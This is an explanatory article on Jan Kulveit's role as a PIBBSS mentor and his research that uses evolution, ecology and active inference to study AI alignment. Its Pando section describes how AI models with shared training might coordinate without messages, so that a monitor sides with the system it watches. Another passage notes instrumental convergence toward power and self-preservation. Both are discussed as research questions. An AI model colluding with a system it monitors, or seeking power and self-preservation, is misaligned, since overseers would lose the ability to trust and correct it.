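# Jan Kulveit as a PIBBSS mentor and his use of natural and social systems to study AI alignment

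## What PIBBSS is and what is known of Kulveit's mentoring

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. An automatic procedure adjusts a system's internal numbers until its outputs score well, and the system may pick up aims that nobody chose. Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS) is a research fellowship that brings people from other fields to this problem. Since 2022 it has recruited biologists, neuroscientists, physicists, philosophers and occasionally lawyers, and paired most of them with alignment researchers for about three months.

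PIBBSS has publicly named the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit as one of its mentors, but it does not appear to have said whom he mentored. Kulveit began as a physicist in Prague, working on networks and on phase transitions, the abrupt changes in which a whole system reorganises, as when water freezes. According to his profile on the site of MATS, another training programme for alignment researchers, he holds a doctorate from Charles University and then worked on alignment and risks to humanity's survival at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. During the covid pandemic he co-founded a forecasting project and advised several governments and the World Health Organization. He now leads the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) at Charles University, which studies systems made up of people and AIs together.

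Kulveit credited Nora Ammann, TJ Jha and Anna Gajdova with founding the programme in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024). Their first call, for the summer of 2022, sought applicants from fields ranging from evolutionary biology and statistical mechanics to legal theory and media studies. A grant from the Long-Term Future Fund paid for that summer's programme. PIBBSS listed three partners: two existential risk initiatives for students, one Swiss and one at Stanford, and the Center for Theoretical Study at Charles University.

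In PIBBSS's original design, an alignment researcher acting as mentor proposed a project built around a biological or social system, and PIBBSS then looked for a fellow with graduate-level experience of that system. After a six-week reading group on AI risk, the fellow worked full time for twelve weeks on a stipend of $3,000 a month. The cohort also met at two retreats. The organisers added more structure in 2023, according to PIBBSS's *Retrospective*. Fellows spent the second half of the summer together in a Prague office and wrote three progress reports, including a "pre-mortem" on how the project might fail. They presented their work at a closing symposium that drew about 170 visitors.

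### The argument for the programme

The case for using natural and social systems to study AI alignment starts from their similarities to AI systems. Brains, ecosystems, languages and institutions learn, adapt and keep working when parts of them fail. Many behave as if they had goals, and some change suddenly at a threshold. AI systems already have several of these properties, and alignment researchers worry about future systems that will have more of them. Few people would dispute these similarities, but they do not establish much by themselves.

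The argument's next step is that some of what scientists know about natural systems also applies to artificial ones. In 2021 the organisers had a particular reason to want this to be true. Alignment was meant to solve a problem that had not yet arisen, in a technology nobody had yet built, so researchers could not run the usual engineering experiments. Existing intelligent systems were the closest thing they had to data. That reason is somewhat weaker now that researchers can experiment directly on capable AI systems. The fellowship has changed accordingly, and PIBBSS noted more work on present-day machine learning in 2024 than in 2023.

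This step is the most vulnerable part of the argument, because two systems can share a property for different reasons. One example is robustness, the subject of one of the organisers' own sample projects. Biologists have two explanations for why organisms tolerate so much damage and mutation. One is that robust designs are so numerous that even a random search tends to find them. The other is that natural selection favours robustness, because lineages that break easily die out. The difference matters for whether training will produce AI systems whose good behaviour survives a change of circumstances. If robust designs are numerous in the space that training searches, training might find them without any pressure towards robustness. If organisms are robust only because of selection, someone would have to build a comparable pressure into training. Knowing that organisms are robust does not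 settle which explanation is right, and a finding transfers only if the mechanism behind it is present in both systems.

The last premise is that checking this takes two kinds of expert. Ammann calls the work epistemic translation, which means carrying a finding from one field to another while checking where the likeness between the two holds and where it breaks. A translator has to know both the source field and alignment in detail, identify the ideas they share, and think the comparison through far enough to see whether it is still informative. The organisers thought that very few people could do this alone, and gave Steve Byrnes, an alignment researcher who taught himself neuroscience, as an exception. Most other alignment researchers lacked the time, and most biologists had no reason to learn about alignment, which a funded summer with a mentor was meant to give them.

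### Shallow analogies

Before the first fellowship began, the organisers conceded that the programme might produce analogies that were "at best useless and at worst confusing". It is easy to compare a company to an ant colony, or training to evolution, but the comparison may add nothing, or may mislead by importing assumptions that hold only in the original case. As an example from their own field, the organisers cited an attack by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research, on forecasts that use biological quantities, such as the computing power of the brain, to estimate when advanced AI will arrive.

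The organisers' answer was to pair each fellow with a mentor. The fellow knows the source field well enough to notice when an analogy rests on an oversimplified textbook version of it, and the mentor knows enough about AI to notice when the mechanism has no counterpart there. Their wider research communities can also criticise whatever the pair publishes. To choose between projects before anyone had done the work, the organisers used a rough proxy, which was whether an alignment researcher was excited enough about a project to spend a summer on it. They expected many attempts to fail and argued that a few successes would make up for the failures.

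This is a reasonable answer, but it depends on some things that the programme could not guarantee. A mentor's excitement shows how promising an idea looks to someone who already likes it. Both members of a pair have also spent a summer on the analogy, which gives them some reason to find that it holds. Testing the analogy therefore depends heavily on outside critics, who need something to read. In its review of 2022, its first year, PIBBSS judged that too little of the research had turned into output that others could use, and called this perhaps the main thing to improve. Fellows from universities had tended to aim for journal papers, which take a long time, when a forum post would have exposed the idea to criticism within weeks.

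There is at least some evidence that pairs notice when a method from one field doesn't transfer well to another. One fellow from the 2023 cohort reported learning that methods from computational neuroscience do not carry over one-to-one to artificial networks, and that some may yield nothing useful for interpretability, the study of how trained models work internally. This is a modest lesson, but the design was meant to produce lessons of this kind.

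Ammann later gave a different defence in another podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *What Biological & Social Systems Can Teach us About AI*. She advised being suspicious of any single analogy, but more confident in a conclusion that several analogies support. Such agreement is much weaker evidence if the analogies share a source of error than if they are independent. Brains, ant colonies and ecosystems all evolved biologically and run on scarce energy. If three comparisons agree because of something that living things share and AI systems lack, together they provide about as much evidence as one.

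### What the fellowships produced

The organisers have published reviews of the first three summers, and nearly all the figures below are either their own judgements or mentors' answers to their surveys. No outside body appears to have evaluated the programme.

In 2022 there were 20 fellows and 14 mentors. PIBBSS estimated that 6 to 10 fellows made interesting progress on a promising line of research, and that 11 to 15 gained significant exposure to AI risk. It believed the summer had made a real difference to 12 fellows, many of whom had known little or nothing about AI risk before. Of the ten mentors who answered a survey, eight said mentoring was at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done, and six of those eight said it was better. Four mentors did not respond, and those who enjoyed the programme may have been more likely to respond.

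The 2022 review breaks down which projects worked. Slightly more than half of the projects dealt with the conceptual foundations of intelligent systems. These included work on complex systems, the nature of minds, and agent foundations, which tries to define precisely what it means to be an agent or to have a goal. About half of this group gained what the organisers called research momentum. Another quarter to a third of the projects aimed at the foundations of prosaic alignment, alignment work on AI built with today's machine learning methods. Their results varied more, and mentors were noticeably less excited afterwards.

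The organisers attributed the difference to vocabulary. A decision theorist or a physicist of complex systems already asks questions of the same form as those in agent foundations, and uses many of the same terms, so they can have useful discussions with a mentor from the first day. Someone who wants to use evolutionary theory to explain a particular behaviour of a neural network must first work out what in the network corresponds to a population, a trait or a generation, and nobody had a good enough account of that. Most of the prosaic projects that went well had fellows who already knew some machine learning. PIBBSS admitted that it had not taught the other fellows enough to make up for this, and planned to teach more.

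The explanation is plausible, but it would also mean that the projects on agency needed the least translation, because the fellows' home disciplines were already studying nearly the same question. The review's account is close to this, since it describes the programme's contribution to those projects as a gentle pressure on which questions the fellows picked. According to the review, such progress also contributes to alignment mostly indirectly, by helping people foresee how AI will behave. On this reading, the 2022 results support hiring good theorists and steering them towards alignment more strongly than they support the bolder claim that biology can explain things about today's AI systems. Both groups were small, with about eleven fellows in the conceptual group and about five in the prosaic one.

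For 2023, PIBBSS accepted 18 fellows and 11 mentors. The fellows had on average about three more years of research experience than the first cohort, and a handful worked without a mentor. PIBBSS reported being considerably more excited about the research this time, and it listed every project, including practical examples of epistemic translation. Matthew Lutz, who had studied the collective behaviour of predatory army ants, used that background to ask which capabilities might appear in a group of language models that a single, more powerful model would lack, and ran experiments to look for them. An ant colony can do things that none of its members can, so the comparison is reasonable, but it is limited because ants in a colony are close relatives that evolved together, and a group of language models has no such history.

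Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, studied social systems. His project proposed strict liability and punitive damages to make AI developers bear the cost of the risks they create, including risks too large to insure. Most of the 2023 fellows studied natural systems instead, and the organisers said this was because they had attracted more interest from neuroscientists, evolutionary theorists and researchers in similar fields. They had noticed the same imbalance a year earlier, when few political or legal theorists applied.

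The 2024 fellowship moved to an AI safety office in London. Of nine mentors who answered the question, eight said they were "pretty likely" or "somewhat likely" to want to mentor again, and six of eight rated the outcome of their project at least seven out of ten. Aron Vallinder's project that year was on cultural evolution, or how habits and norms spread and change as people copy one another. He studied whether indirect reciprocity, which means helping those who have a record of helping others even if they have never helped you, could emerge among language models. PIBBSS reported that AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems, had accepted the work as an extended abstract. Other fellows looked more closely at the internals of current AI systems. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, examined the features that a common interpretability tool extracts from language models. He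 found that these features, which researchers often treat as independent, occur together in skewed patterns.

There seems to be no comparable public review of the 2025 or 2026 fellowships, so the record of results stops in 2024. The organisation began to employ researchers on longer terms in January 2024. That July, Ammann left the directorship to join ARIA, a British government research agency, and Lucas Teixeira and Dusan Nesic took over, as Ammann (2024) announced in *New Executive Team & Board*. The organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but the fellowship keeps the PIBBSS name. It has also advertised two-year postdoctoral posts in Toronto on the mathematics of interpretability, some of it borrowed from physics. The summer 2026 fellowship took place in London. The next is planned for Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027, with room for about 20 researchers,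 and PIBBSS reported having more than 73 alumni. Applicants for Cape Town did not need a project in mind, because the organisers help them develop one during the interviews and then find a suitable mentor. Under the original rule, mentors made proposals and fellows responded to them.

### Kulveit's part

In its call for the 2024 fellowship, PIBBSS named four alignment researchers as past mentors: John Wentworth, Abram Demski, Davidad and Jan Kulveit. The programme had run only twice by then, so Kulveit must have mentored in 2022, in 2023 or in both. PIBBSS gave the same four names in its call for 2025, so it is unclear whether he also mentored in 2024. In their review of 2022, the organisers thanked him among some thirty people who had helped. They thanked the mentors separately, so this does not show that he mentored that summer.

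None of the three reviews matches fellows with mentors, so Kulveit's fellows and any work they produced with him remain undocumented. The 2023 review quotes mentors anonymously, and one or more of the quotations could be his. Lutz's project on ants and Vallinder's on language models are both close to Kulveit's interests, but nothing in the reviews indicates that he mentored either.

His institutional ties to the programme are much better documented. In 2022 he and Tomáš Gavenčiak founded the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS) at the Center for Theoretical Study, a partner in the first PIBBSS fellowship. The group's announcement named two initial collaborators, Mihaly Barasz and Gavin Leech, who appear with Gavenčiak in the same PIBBSS list of thanks. Ammann worked part time for ACS as a researcher and research manager while she was building PIBBSS, and the Foresight Institute's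 *Nora Ammann* lists both affiliations. Clem von Stengel, who directed the 2024 fellowship, co-wrote a paper with Kulveit on active inference, a theory from neuroscience. The Center for Theoretical Study's *Natural and artificial intelligence* lists von Stengel and Ammann as contributors to the research that Kulveit coordinates. PIBBSS also lists ACS among the places where its alumni have gone to work.

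In an AXRP interview, Kulveit called PIBBSS "a very nearby entity" and said that it overlapped a lot in taste with his own group, ACS. He said that ACS keeps to questions where physics, mathematics, complex systems research or machine learning can help, so it would never have taken on Weil's legal work on liability, which he thought a great example of what the fellowship makes possible. ACS also tries to give people lasting jobs, whereas PIBBSS fellows usually leave after a summer, and he considered its projects somewhat more ambitious than a fellowship allows. Because the two groups have so many people in common, it is hard to tell how much of the complex-systems thinking in PIBBSS's projects comes from Kulveit's mentoring, and how much from Ammann or from a shared circle of friends and colleagues in Prague.

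One of the sample projects that the organisers published in 2021 is credited to Kulveit. It is a proposal in systems ecology to study whether the flow of energy through an ecosystem can help predict if AI will take the form of a few general agents or many specialised services. The reviews do not record whether a fellow ever took it up.

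## Evolution and ecology as guides to AI systems

Sharks and dolphins have similar body shapes, although their distant ancestors looked nothing alike. Both hunt in water, where a streamlined body saves energy at speed, so natural selection pushed both lineages towards one. This is convergent evolution, in which unrelated lineages develop similar features because they face similar pressures. Animals can also share a feature through common descent, meaning they inherited it from the same ancestor. *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment* (Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar, 2023) gives hooves as an example. Hooves are widespread, so they cannot be much of a handicap, but if hoofed animals inherited them from a common ancestor, their success counts as only one piece of evidence, however many species have them. Visual organs are much better evidence of a general pressure because they may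 have evolved independently hundreds of times.

If a feature evolves independently from several starting points, something probably favours it. Kulveit and Hadshar imagine alien scientists who have digital models of Earth's animals and some of their evolutionary history, but know nothing about the physics of our universe. They guess that these scientists could work out a fair amount of that physics from cases like the shark and the dolphin. On this view, alignment researchers are in a similar position because they know little about the laws that govern intelligence but have many examples of evolved intelligence.

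To apply this idea to AI, a researcher also has to work out the conditions under which the pressure operates, which Kulveit and Hadshar call the basin of convergence, and show that AI systems meet them. The basin for the shark's shape includes hunting fish in a certain way and seems to include having a backbone. Squid and octopuses hunt in the same seas without one, and their bodies are quite different. Every case of convergence depends on some earlier accident like this, and Kulveit and Hadshar concede that it can be very hard to tell which accidents matter.

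Kulveit and Hadshar suggest looking for features that recur in culture, technology and software as well as in biology, since a pressure that acts on all of these is more likely to act on AI. Examples from outside biology also help to rule out similarities that come only from something living things share, although human brains produced all of these examples. They accept critics' objection that biology is very different from AI, but reply that evolution has also searched through methods of control and ways of processing information, which depend less on living tissue.

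### Features that might recur in AI

Multicellular life evolved independently at least 11 times. One likely reason is that cells that stay together can specialise: some grow flagella, whip-like tails that move the group, while others process food. Kulveit and Hadshar compare this to comparative advantage in economics, the principle that two parties can both gain by specialising and trading even if one is better at everything. They think similar pressures might lead groups of language models to form larger systems. They add that these pressures would be weaker if a single individual could easily become more capable or if individuals found it hard to coordinate, because specialisation would then bring smaller gains.

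Agency also recurs, though in weak forms. Kulveit and Hadshar use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and goals. The more this helps, the more of an agent the system is. It helps with many animals, but an observer usually also needs to know a lot about their instincts, habits and limitations. Kulveit and Hadshar tentatively guess that pursuing goals consistently takes a lot of information processing, which is often not worthwhile for an animal. If so, an AI system with limited computation might also rely on habits, but abundant computation would remove the pressure that keeps most animals from becoming stronger agents.

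Higher intelligence evolved several times, in apes, crows, whales and elephants among others. One hypothesis is that social life drove it. Modelling a fixed environment brings diminishing returns, but when the environment that matters is other minds, each improvement in one animal puts pressure on its rivals to improve too. A commenter on *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment* pointed out that octopuses are intelligent but mostly solitary. Another replied that the relevant pressure is the need to predict other members of one's species, which can also come from deception or courtship, and cited the sophisticated signalling of octopuses and their relatives. That may be right, but it extends the hypothesis to nearly any animal that mates or competes, which makes it harder to test. Kulveit and Hadshar did not claim that social pressure was the only route. They describe their last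 candidate, sentience, as highly speculative.

The same reasoning can count against ideas that alignment researchers already hold. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will all seek power and self-preservation, because these help with almost any goal. *Contingency*, a related post on the role of accident in evolution, discusses the worry that such dangerous features are convergent. If they are, developers who avoid them in one design will probably meet them again in the next, whereas developers could avoid features that depend on a particular choice by choosing differently. Kulveit and Hadshar think it plausible that advanced AI lies outside some of the assumed basins, or that the pressures are weaker than researchers suppose. They do not show this for any particular feature, and they mainly ask people who assume convergence to state what it depends on.

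### Convergent abstractions

Kulveit later applied the idea to concepts. In *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, Kulveit (2026) proposes that different learners arrive at the same abstraction, a summary that omits most of the detail, when they face similar pressures and learn in similar environments. An exact, atom-by-atom description of an apple would need about 10<sup>25</sup> numbers, but a handful, such as its position and momentum, are often enough to predict what it will do. Computation always takes resources, so every learner benefits from compressing its data this way, and Kulveit expects basic abstractions such as solid objects to be very common. He expects less agreement between learners that have different senses, live at different scales or learn from different data.

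He offers this as a more modest alternative to the natural abstraction hypothesis of John Wentworth, another PIBBSS mentor. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth defines abstraction as summarising the information from one part of the world that is relevant far away. The standard example is temperature, which leaves out the motion of each molecule in a gas but captures much of what matters at a distance. Wentworth hypothesises that most human concepts work like this and that a wide range of minds will arrive at roughly the same ones. Kulveit accepts that learners often agree on a concept, but he denies that their agreement shows the concept to be a feature of the world, since it might instead reflect pressures that those learners happen to share.

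His main evidence comes from work by Fort and colleagues on image classifiers. An ordinary classifier labels photographs of apples correctly, but a slight change to the pixels, barely visible to a person, can make it label an apple a toaster with great confidence, which suggests that it hasn't learned the human concept. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image and required the answers to agree. These classifiers were much harder to fool, and the changes that did fool them made sense to people. For example, an image of an elephant altered to pass as a dinosaur was greener and had spikes. Kulveit concludes that learners given pictures from the internet converge on the human concept of an elephant, but only if their design makes them treat an object as the same at different scales.

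The experiment clearly shows that agreement on ordinary examples can hide a difference. It does less to settle which of the two hypotheses is right. Real objects stay the same when someone views them from further away, so Wentworth could reply that the new classifiers learned the human concept because their design matched the world better.

The distinction matters most for moral concepts. Some people believe that training gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 3 a general and perhaps natural concept of goodness. If that concept is natural, people have more reason to trust capable AI systems with important decisions. If it is only convergent under narrow conditions, it could match the human concept in nearly every familiar case but diverge from it when a powerful system optimises hard for it, as the apple and the toaster did. Kulveit says he does not know which is true.

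Several commenters doubted that the two hypotheses really differ. One compared them to the convergent evolution of wings and the physical laws of flight, which are two aspects of the same phenomenon. This is a fair objection to a sharp separation, but predicting what a particular AI system will learn is like predicting which animals will have wings, which the laws of flight do not determine. Another commenter argued that the important pressures, to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently, are nearly universal, so learners should share many concepts even if their senses differ. This commenter guessed that "good" is not one of those concepts, in which case Kulveit's worry about morality would remain.

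Another exchange was about whether similarity is objective. Colours that form a tight cluster when described by their red, green and blue components may not do so when described by hue, saturation and lightness. If concepts are clusters, they seem to depend on the choice of description. A defender of natural abstractions replied that information theory avoids this choice. His example was a set of points drawn from two sources and then distorted until no clusters remained. The shortest description of the data still involved two sources, so a learner could recover the concept. This answers the objection for that example, but it does not show that most human concepts survive such changes.

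### Human evolution and sudden jumps in ability

Some alignment researchers fear a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly grow across many fields and the methods that kept it safe stop working. They often cite the fact that evolution worked slowly for billions of years, and then human abilities grew enormously within a very short time by evolutionary standards. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, argues that this history provides no evidence about AI.

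Pope's explanation is that animals lose nearly everything they have learned when they die. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Human culture saved part of what each generation had learned. Even if it saved only one part in ten thousand, knowledge would accumulate about 100,000 times faster than genetic change. AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate, because they put most of their computing power into training one large model and keep what it learns. Pope still thinks AI could advance very quickly, for instance by contributing to AI research, but he expects a less abrupt change that developers can study as it happens.

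Kulveit (2023) replied in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, after Pope's essay won first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. He used the argument from convergence, noting that animals have many ways to pass on what they acquire in life, including teaching, imitation, hormones and lasting changes to the environment such as beaver dams. About a tenth of the neurons in two regions of the monkey brain respond both when the monkey acts and when it watches another perform the same action, which looks like substantial machinery for imitation. If so many lineages evolved ways to keep what animals acquire from being lost at death, it is odd that a huge gain remained for humans alone.

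Kulveit suggests that culture may have been a new kind of search, in which ideas spread from brain to brain and improved much faster than genes. Our ancestors could have discovered fire, language and trade in quick succession this way. He imagines them gaining an enormous advantage by repeating one exact string of 128 bits. They could have been able to transmit the string for ages before they found it, and the change would have been sudden when they did. We also can't infer the original cause from modern humans, because their genes have adapted to culture for some ten thousand generations. Similarly, the differences between chihuahuas and wolves don't show that the ancestors of chihuahuas were unusually loyal.

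Pope answered that the channels available to animals are saturated. Each generation of monkeys teaches the next about as much as it learned from the last, so monkeys get a fixed advantage, while only human culture keeps growing. A commenter supported this with Neanderthal stone tools, which the commenter said did not advance in 500,000 years. Saturation explains why the animal channels listed never led to anything like human history, but not why the human channel escaped the limit. Kulveit thinks symbolic language may have worked like a modem on an old telephone line, where a better code suddenly let the same wire carry far more. Another commenter placed the real break at the invention of farming, which happened independently in six places. That is convergence in the sense used above, and it makes a single lucky discovery an unlikely explanation for farming. But all six populations already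 had language and culture, so it is little evidence about how those began.

Kulveit concludes only that the comparison with evolution remains open, because Pope's argument requires us to understand what caused the human jump, and we do not. He is equally sceptical of people who use the comparison to confidently predict a sudden jump. Pope's point about how developers spend their computing power does not depend on human history, and Kulveit disputes it only briefly. He says that AI systems learn very inefficiently, and notes that GPT-4 forgot whatever a user had explained once the user opened a new chat.

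### Energy, specialists and generalists

The ecology project credited to Kulveit in 2021 concerns which kinds of AI will become common. It starts from the observation that energy-rich ecosystems, such as tropical rainforests, contain a great many species, many of which get their energy in relatively simple ways. Where energy is scarce, there are fewer species, and several of them are more versatile at finding food. If computing power affects AI systems as energy affects ecosystems, abundant computing power might favour an economy of specialised AI services over a few general agents.

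An example shows why energy could have this effect. Suppose a population needs 100 units of energy a year and eats only one kind of fruit, which supplies 2 per cent of the energy in its ecosystem. In an ecosystem with 10,000 units, the fruit supplies 200 and the population survives. In one with 1,000 units, the fruit supplies only 20, so the animals must eat other things as well or die out.

The pattern itself is less certain, and one question in the proposal was whether it holds in deserts, mountains and seas. Rainforests are also home to chimpanzees and orangutans, which are among the most versatile foragers. The tropics differ from colder regions in more than energy, and extra resources sometimes reduce diversity. For example, fertilising a meadow often lets a few fast-growing plants shade out the others. The proposal therefore also included the question of whether existing mathematical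 models of energy flow and metabolism could explain how specialised each organism becomes.

The analogy between energy and computing power is weaker still. A versatile animal must feed its large brain every day and cannot pass a trained copy of it to another species, whereas a developer pays once to train a general model and can then run copies of it for thousands of jobs. More computing power makes that training easier to afford. AI also doesn't meet one of the conditions that Kulveit and Hadshar attached to specialisation, since developers can make an individual model more capable by enlarging it. The closest counterpart to energy may be customer demand, because a narrow service survives only if enough people will pay for it. The proposal allowed for this, since its questions covered economic incentives as well as computing.

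In 2026 the most capable AI models are general. The same model can write software, do mathematics and answer medical questions, and such models have replaced many narrower tools even as computing power has grown more plentiful, which is the opposite of the simple prediction. Companies have reintroduced specialisation by giving copies of the models different instructions and tools and combining them into teams. According to *How to Count AIs*, an article on legal liability, what people call a single agent is often a group of instances based on several models. The prediction therefore fails for trained models and is more accurate for the jobs they do, though this is one history with no energy-poor world to compare it with.

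No one is known to have carried out the project. In 2022, the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group took up a related subject, which it called "ecosystems of AI services". It defined these as collections of systems that vary in power and specialisation, in which no single agent can take over the rest. Safety in such an ecosystem depends on more than the aims of each system. The group wanted to know what forms selection would push these ecosystems towards, and whether patterns of cooperation could emerge that pursue goals nobody gave them.

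### Pando and the counting of AIs

Comparing specialists with generalists requires a way to count AI systems, and biology suggests that there may be no single right way. Kulveit (2025), in *The Pando Problem*, uses the example of Pando, a grove of about 47,000 quaking aspens in Utah. The trees are genetically identical and grow from one root system, so by some estimates Pando is the largest organism on Earth. Yet felling one trunk leaves the others standing. Counting by genes would include a cutting planted elsewhere, whereas counting by roots would exclude the cutting but include a branch grafted on from another aspen. Molter (2019), in *Biological individuality in fungi*, likewise found several overlapping individuals in one patch of mushrooms, depending on whether he counted units of evolution or of physiology.

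Kulveit lists several things that "an AI" could mean. It could be a single conversation, or all the conversations that run on one set of weights (the numbers fixed by training). It could be a family of models that keeps its name and character through updates. A character might even move to another developer's model if someone trained that model on enough of the character's conversations. Most broadly, "an AI" could be a group of similarly trained AIs, which might sometimes act like a loose collective. In a person, the equivalents of these nearly always coincide, so people rarely notice that they are distinct.

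The choice has practical consequences. According to *How to Count AIs*, the first question after an AI causes harm is which AI did it. A court that shuts down one conversation has achieved little if the fault lies in the weights. Many safety proposals also have AIs check or compete with one another, which assumes the AIs are separate players. As an analogy, Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fence. He found it easy to stage a fight but hard to have a real one, because one brain knows too much about what both hands will do. Two AIs with similar training might likewise coordinate without exchanging messages if each can predict what the other will do and uses that prediction to guide its own choice.

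The toothpick example overstates the case somewhat, because both hands receive instructions from one brain at the same moment, whereas two copies of a model in separate conversations have not read the same things. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* separates several kinds of overlap that the example treats as one. A developer could have Claude and GPT take turns in one conversation and reward them as a single player, in which case they would share a context and a reward but no weights. Two copies of GPT could work on different halves of a problem with the same weights but separate contexts. Kulveit advises checking whether a safety argument still holds under each way of drawing the boundaries. When one AI monitors another, that means separately testing pairs that share weights, context or rewards, since any of these might be enough to make the monitor side with the system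 it is supposed to watch.

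## Active inference, from brains to language models

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent reduces the gap between what it predicts and what it observes, either by changing its beliefs or by acting on the world. Karl Friston and others developed it to explain brains, and some of them now apply it to all living things. Kulveit uses it to ask where people's goals come from, and whether a system trained only to predict text could develop goals too.

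Active inference builds on predictive processing, the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and mainly passes the prediction errors inwards. In the older account of perception, light hits the eye and successive layers of the brain turn the signal into more and more abstract descriptions. Active inference adds that movement also works through prediction. In the AXRP interview, Kulveit gave the example of someone who predicts that they will be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds. Their hand is empty, so they can either drop the prediction or make it true by picking up the cup. He said that neuroscientists largely accept the claim about perception, but that the claim about action is more controversial.

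### Free energy

The quantity that the agent reduces is its variational free energy, F:

F = E<sub>q</sub>[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)]

Here o is an observation, such as a thermometer reading, and s is the hidden state of the world behind it, such as the true temperature. The agent's model of the world is p(o, s), the probability it gives to that state and that observation occurring together. Its current belief about the hidden state is q(s). E<sub>q</sub> means an average over possible states, weighted by that belief, and ln is the natural logarithm. Rearranging the formula shows what the agent can do about F:

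F = D<sub>KL</sub>[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − ln p(o)

The first term measures how far the agent's belief is from p(s | o), the best belief its model allows after the observation, and is zero when they match. The other term is surprise, which is large when the observation is unlikely under the model. Changing its belief lets the agent reduce only the first term, while acting can also reduce surprise because it changes the observation.

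The term "free energy" comes from statistical physics, where it means a system's average energy minus its temperature times its entropy, a measure of disorder. A system at a fixed temperature settles where free energy is lowest, balancing low energy against high disorder. The agent's formula has the same form if −ln p(o, s) stands for energy, the spread of the belief stands for entropy, and the temperature is one. The energy term favours explanations that are probable under the model, and the entropy term discourages more certainty than the evidence supports. The borrowing is mathematical and involves no literal temperature, as *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) notes for a closely related model of decisions.

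A small example shows the choice between believing and acting. *free energy principle*, an overview of the theory, notes that free energy sometimes reduces to prediction error. Suppose a woman expects her room to be at 22 °C, but the thermometer reads 18 °C. If she trusts both equally and her belief is a single best guess b, then, leaving out constants,

F = ½(18 − b)² + ½(b − 22)²

If she keeps believing the temperature is 22 degrees, F is 8. If she changes her belief to 20, F falls to 4, the lowest she can get it by changing her belief alone. If she turns on the heating until the thermometer reads 22, F falls to zero.

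Her response depends largely on how firmly she holds the expectation. If it counts for a hundredth as much as the thermometer, her best guess drops to 18.04 and F to 0.08, so she can accept that the room is cold. If it counts for a hundred times as much, her best guess drops only to 21.96, and F stays at 7.92 until she warms the room.

### Preferences as predictions

Active inference treats preferences as very firm expectations. Without them, Kulveit said, an agent would mostly try to make its surroundings more predictable, and nothing would push it to eat or keep warm. The usual solution is "fixed priors", expectations that evidence cannot revise. Evolution fixed what people expect their body temperature to be, so someone who is freezing can't just come to expect a lower one. Other expectations are learned and come to work like goals. A person who has learned that they wear a sweater when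 it is 10 °C outside expects to have one on, and so takes one on the way out. Kulveit guesses that evolution connected a general predictive brain to older systems that already controlled the body, since DNA could not specify something like a choice of career.

An agent that maximises a utility function treats how likely an outcome is separately from how good it would be. In active inference, an agent prefers the outcomes to which its preference model gives a high probability. Utilities can be translated into these probabilities and back. In *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems*, Hyland (2026) sets the preferred probability of an outcome in proportion to e<sup>βU</sup>, where U is the outcome's utility and β represents how rational the agent is. The agent then favours outcomes with high utility but is penalised for departing from its habits.

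If the brain uses the same machinery for wishes and expectations, people should confuse the two, which makes the theory differ more from ordinary utility theory. For example, someone hoping to meet a friend might mistake a stranger for them. Kulveit thinks this confusion could explain many of the biases that psychologists list separately.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, objected that a mistaken belief should change to fit the world, but an unmet desire should lead to a change in the world. He asked why, if both are predictions, an agent that predicts holding a cup doesn't just look at a photograph of its hand holding one. Kulveit replied that the difference is real but lies at the edge of the body. A muscle that couldn't contract would be only a sense organ, signalling its position. He said a static photograph would not fit most people's model of the world, but better illusions do work. In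 rubber hand experiments, people watch someone stroke a rubber hand while an assistant strokes their own hidden hand in time with it. They begin to treat the rubber hand as theirs, and react if someone attacks it with a knife. This is a good answer for humans, but it makes an agent's preference for the real cup depend on having a model good enough to detect the fake.

### Human values

Kulveit first applied the theory to alignment in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018). He suggested that many human motivations come from brain processes that each track one variable, such as hunger or social status, predict a desirable level for it, and signal an error when the actual level differs. These signals affect behaviour only through the brain's whole model of the world, so it is nearly impossible to separate what people want from what they believe.

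That is a problem for value learning, the plan to have AI systems infer what people want from what they do or approve of. Kulveit gives the example of a person who strongly predicts failure and suffering, and may act in ways that bring them about because this makes the prediction correct. An AI system that inferred the person's wants from this behaviour alone would conclude that they wanted to fail. It is also unclear what someone's values imply in situations that their model of the world does not cover, and powerful AI could create many such situations.

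A commenter replied that the difficulty is real but that predictive processing adds nothing to it, because standard decision theory already allows different combinations of beliefs and desires to explain the same choices. This seems right about the general problem. Predictive processing does suggest one specific way that inferring beliefs and desires from choices could go wrong, although the commenter also doubted that a predictive agent would do whatever it expects of itself, however unpleasant the result. Kulveit, who noted that he had no formal training in neuroscience, was more confident in the research questions than in his model of the mind.

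### Language models as unusual agents

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov argued in *Predictive Minds* (2023) that a language model is an active inference agent with one part missing. Many researchers at the time instead thought of language models as passive. Some called them "stochastic parrots", and others saw them as simulators that could play any character. Kulveit worried that people were basing safety ideas on the simulator view.

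Brains and language models both contain a model that can generate the kind of input they receive, and both adjust it to reduce prediction error. Training on internet text therefore corresponds to perception. Since the text describes the world, a system that predicts it well should also learn about the world. Kulveit and colleagues cited evidence that language models develop world models. People who thought of language models as parrots had doubted this.

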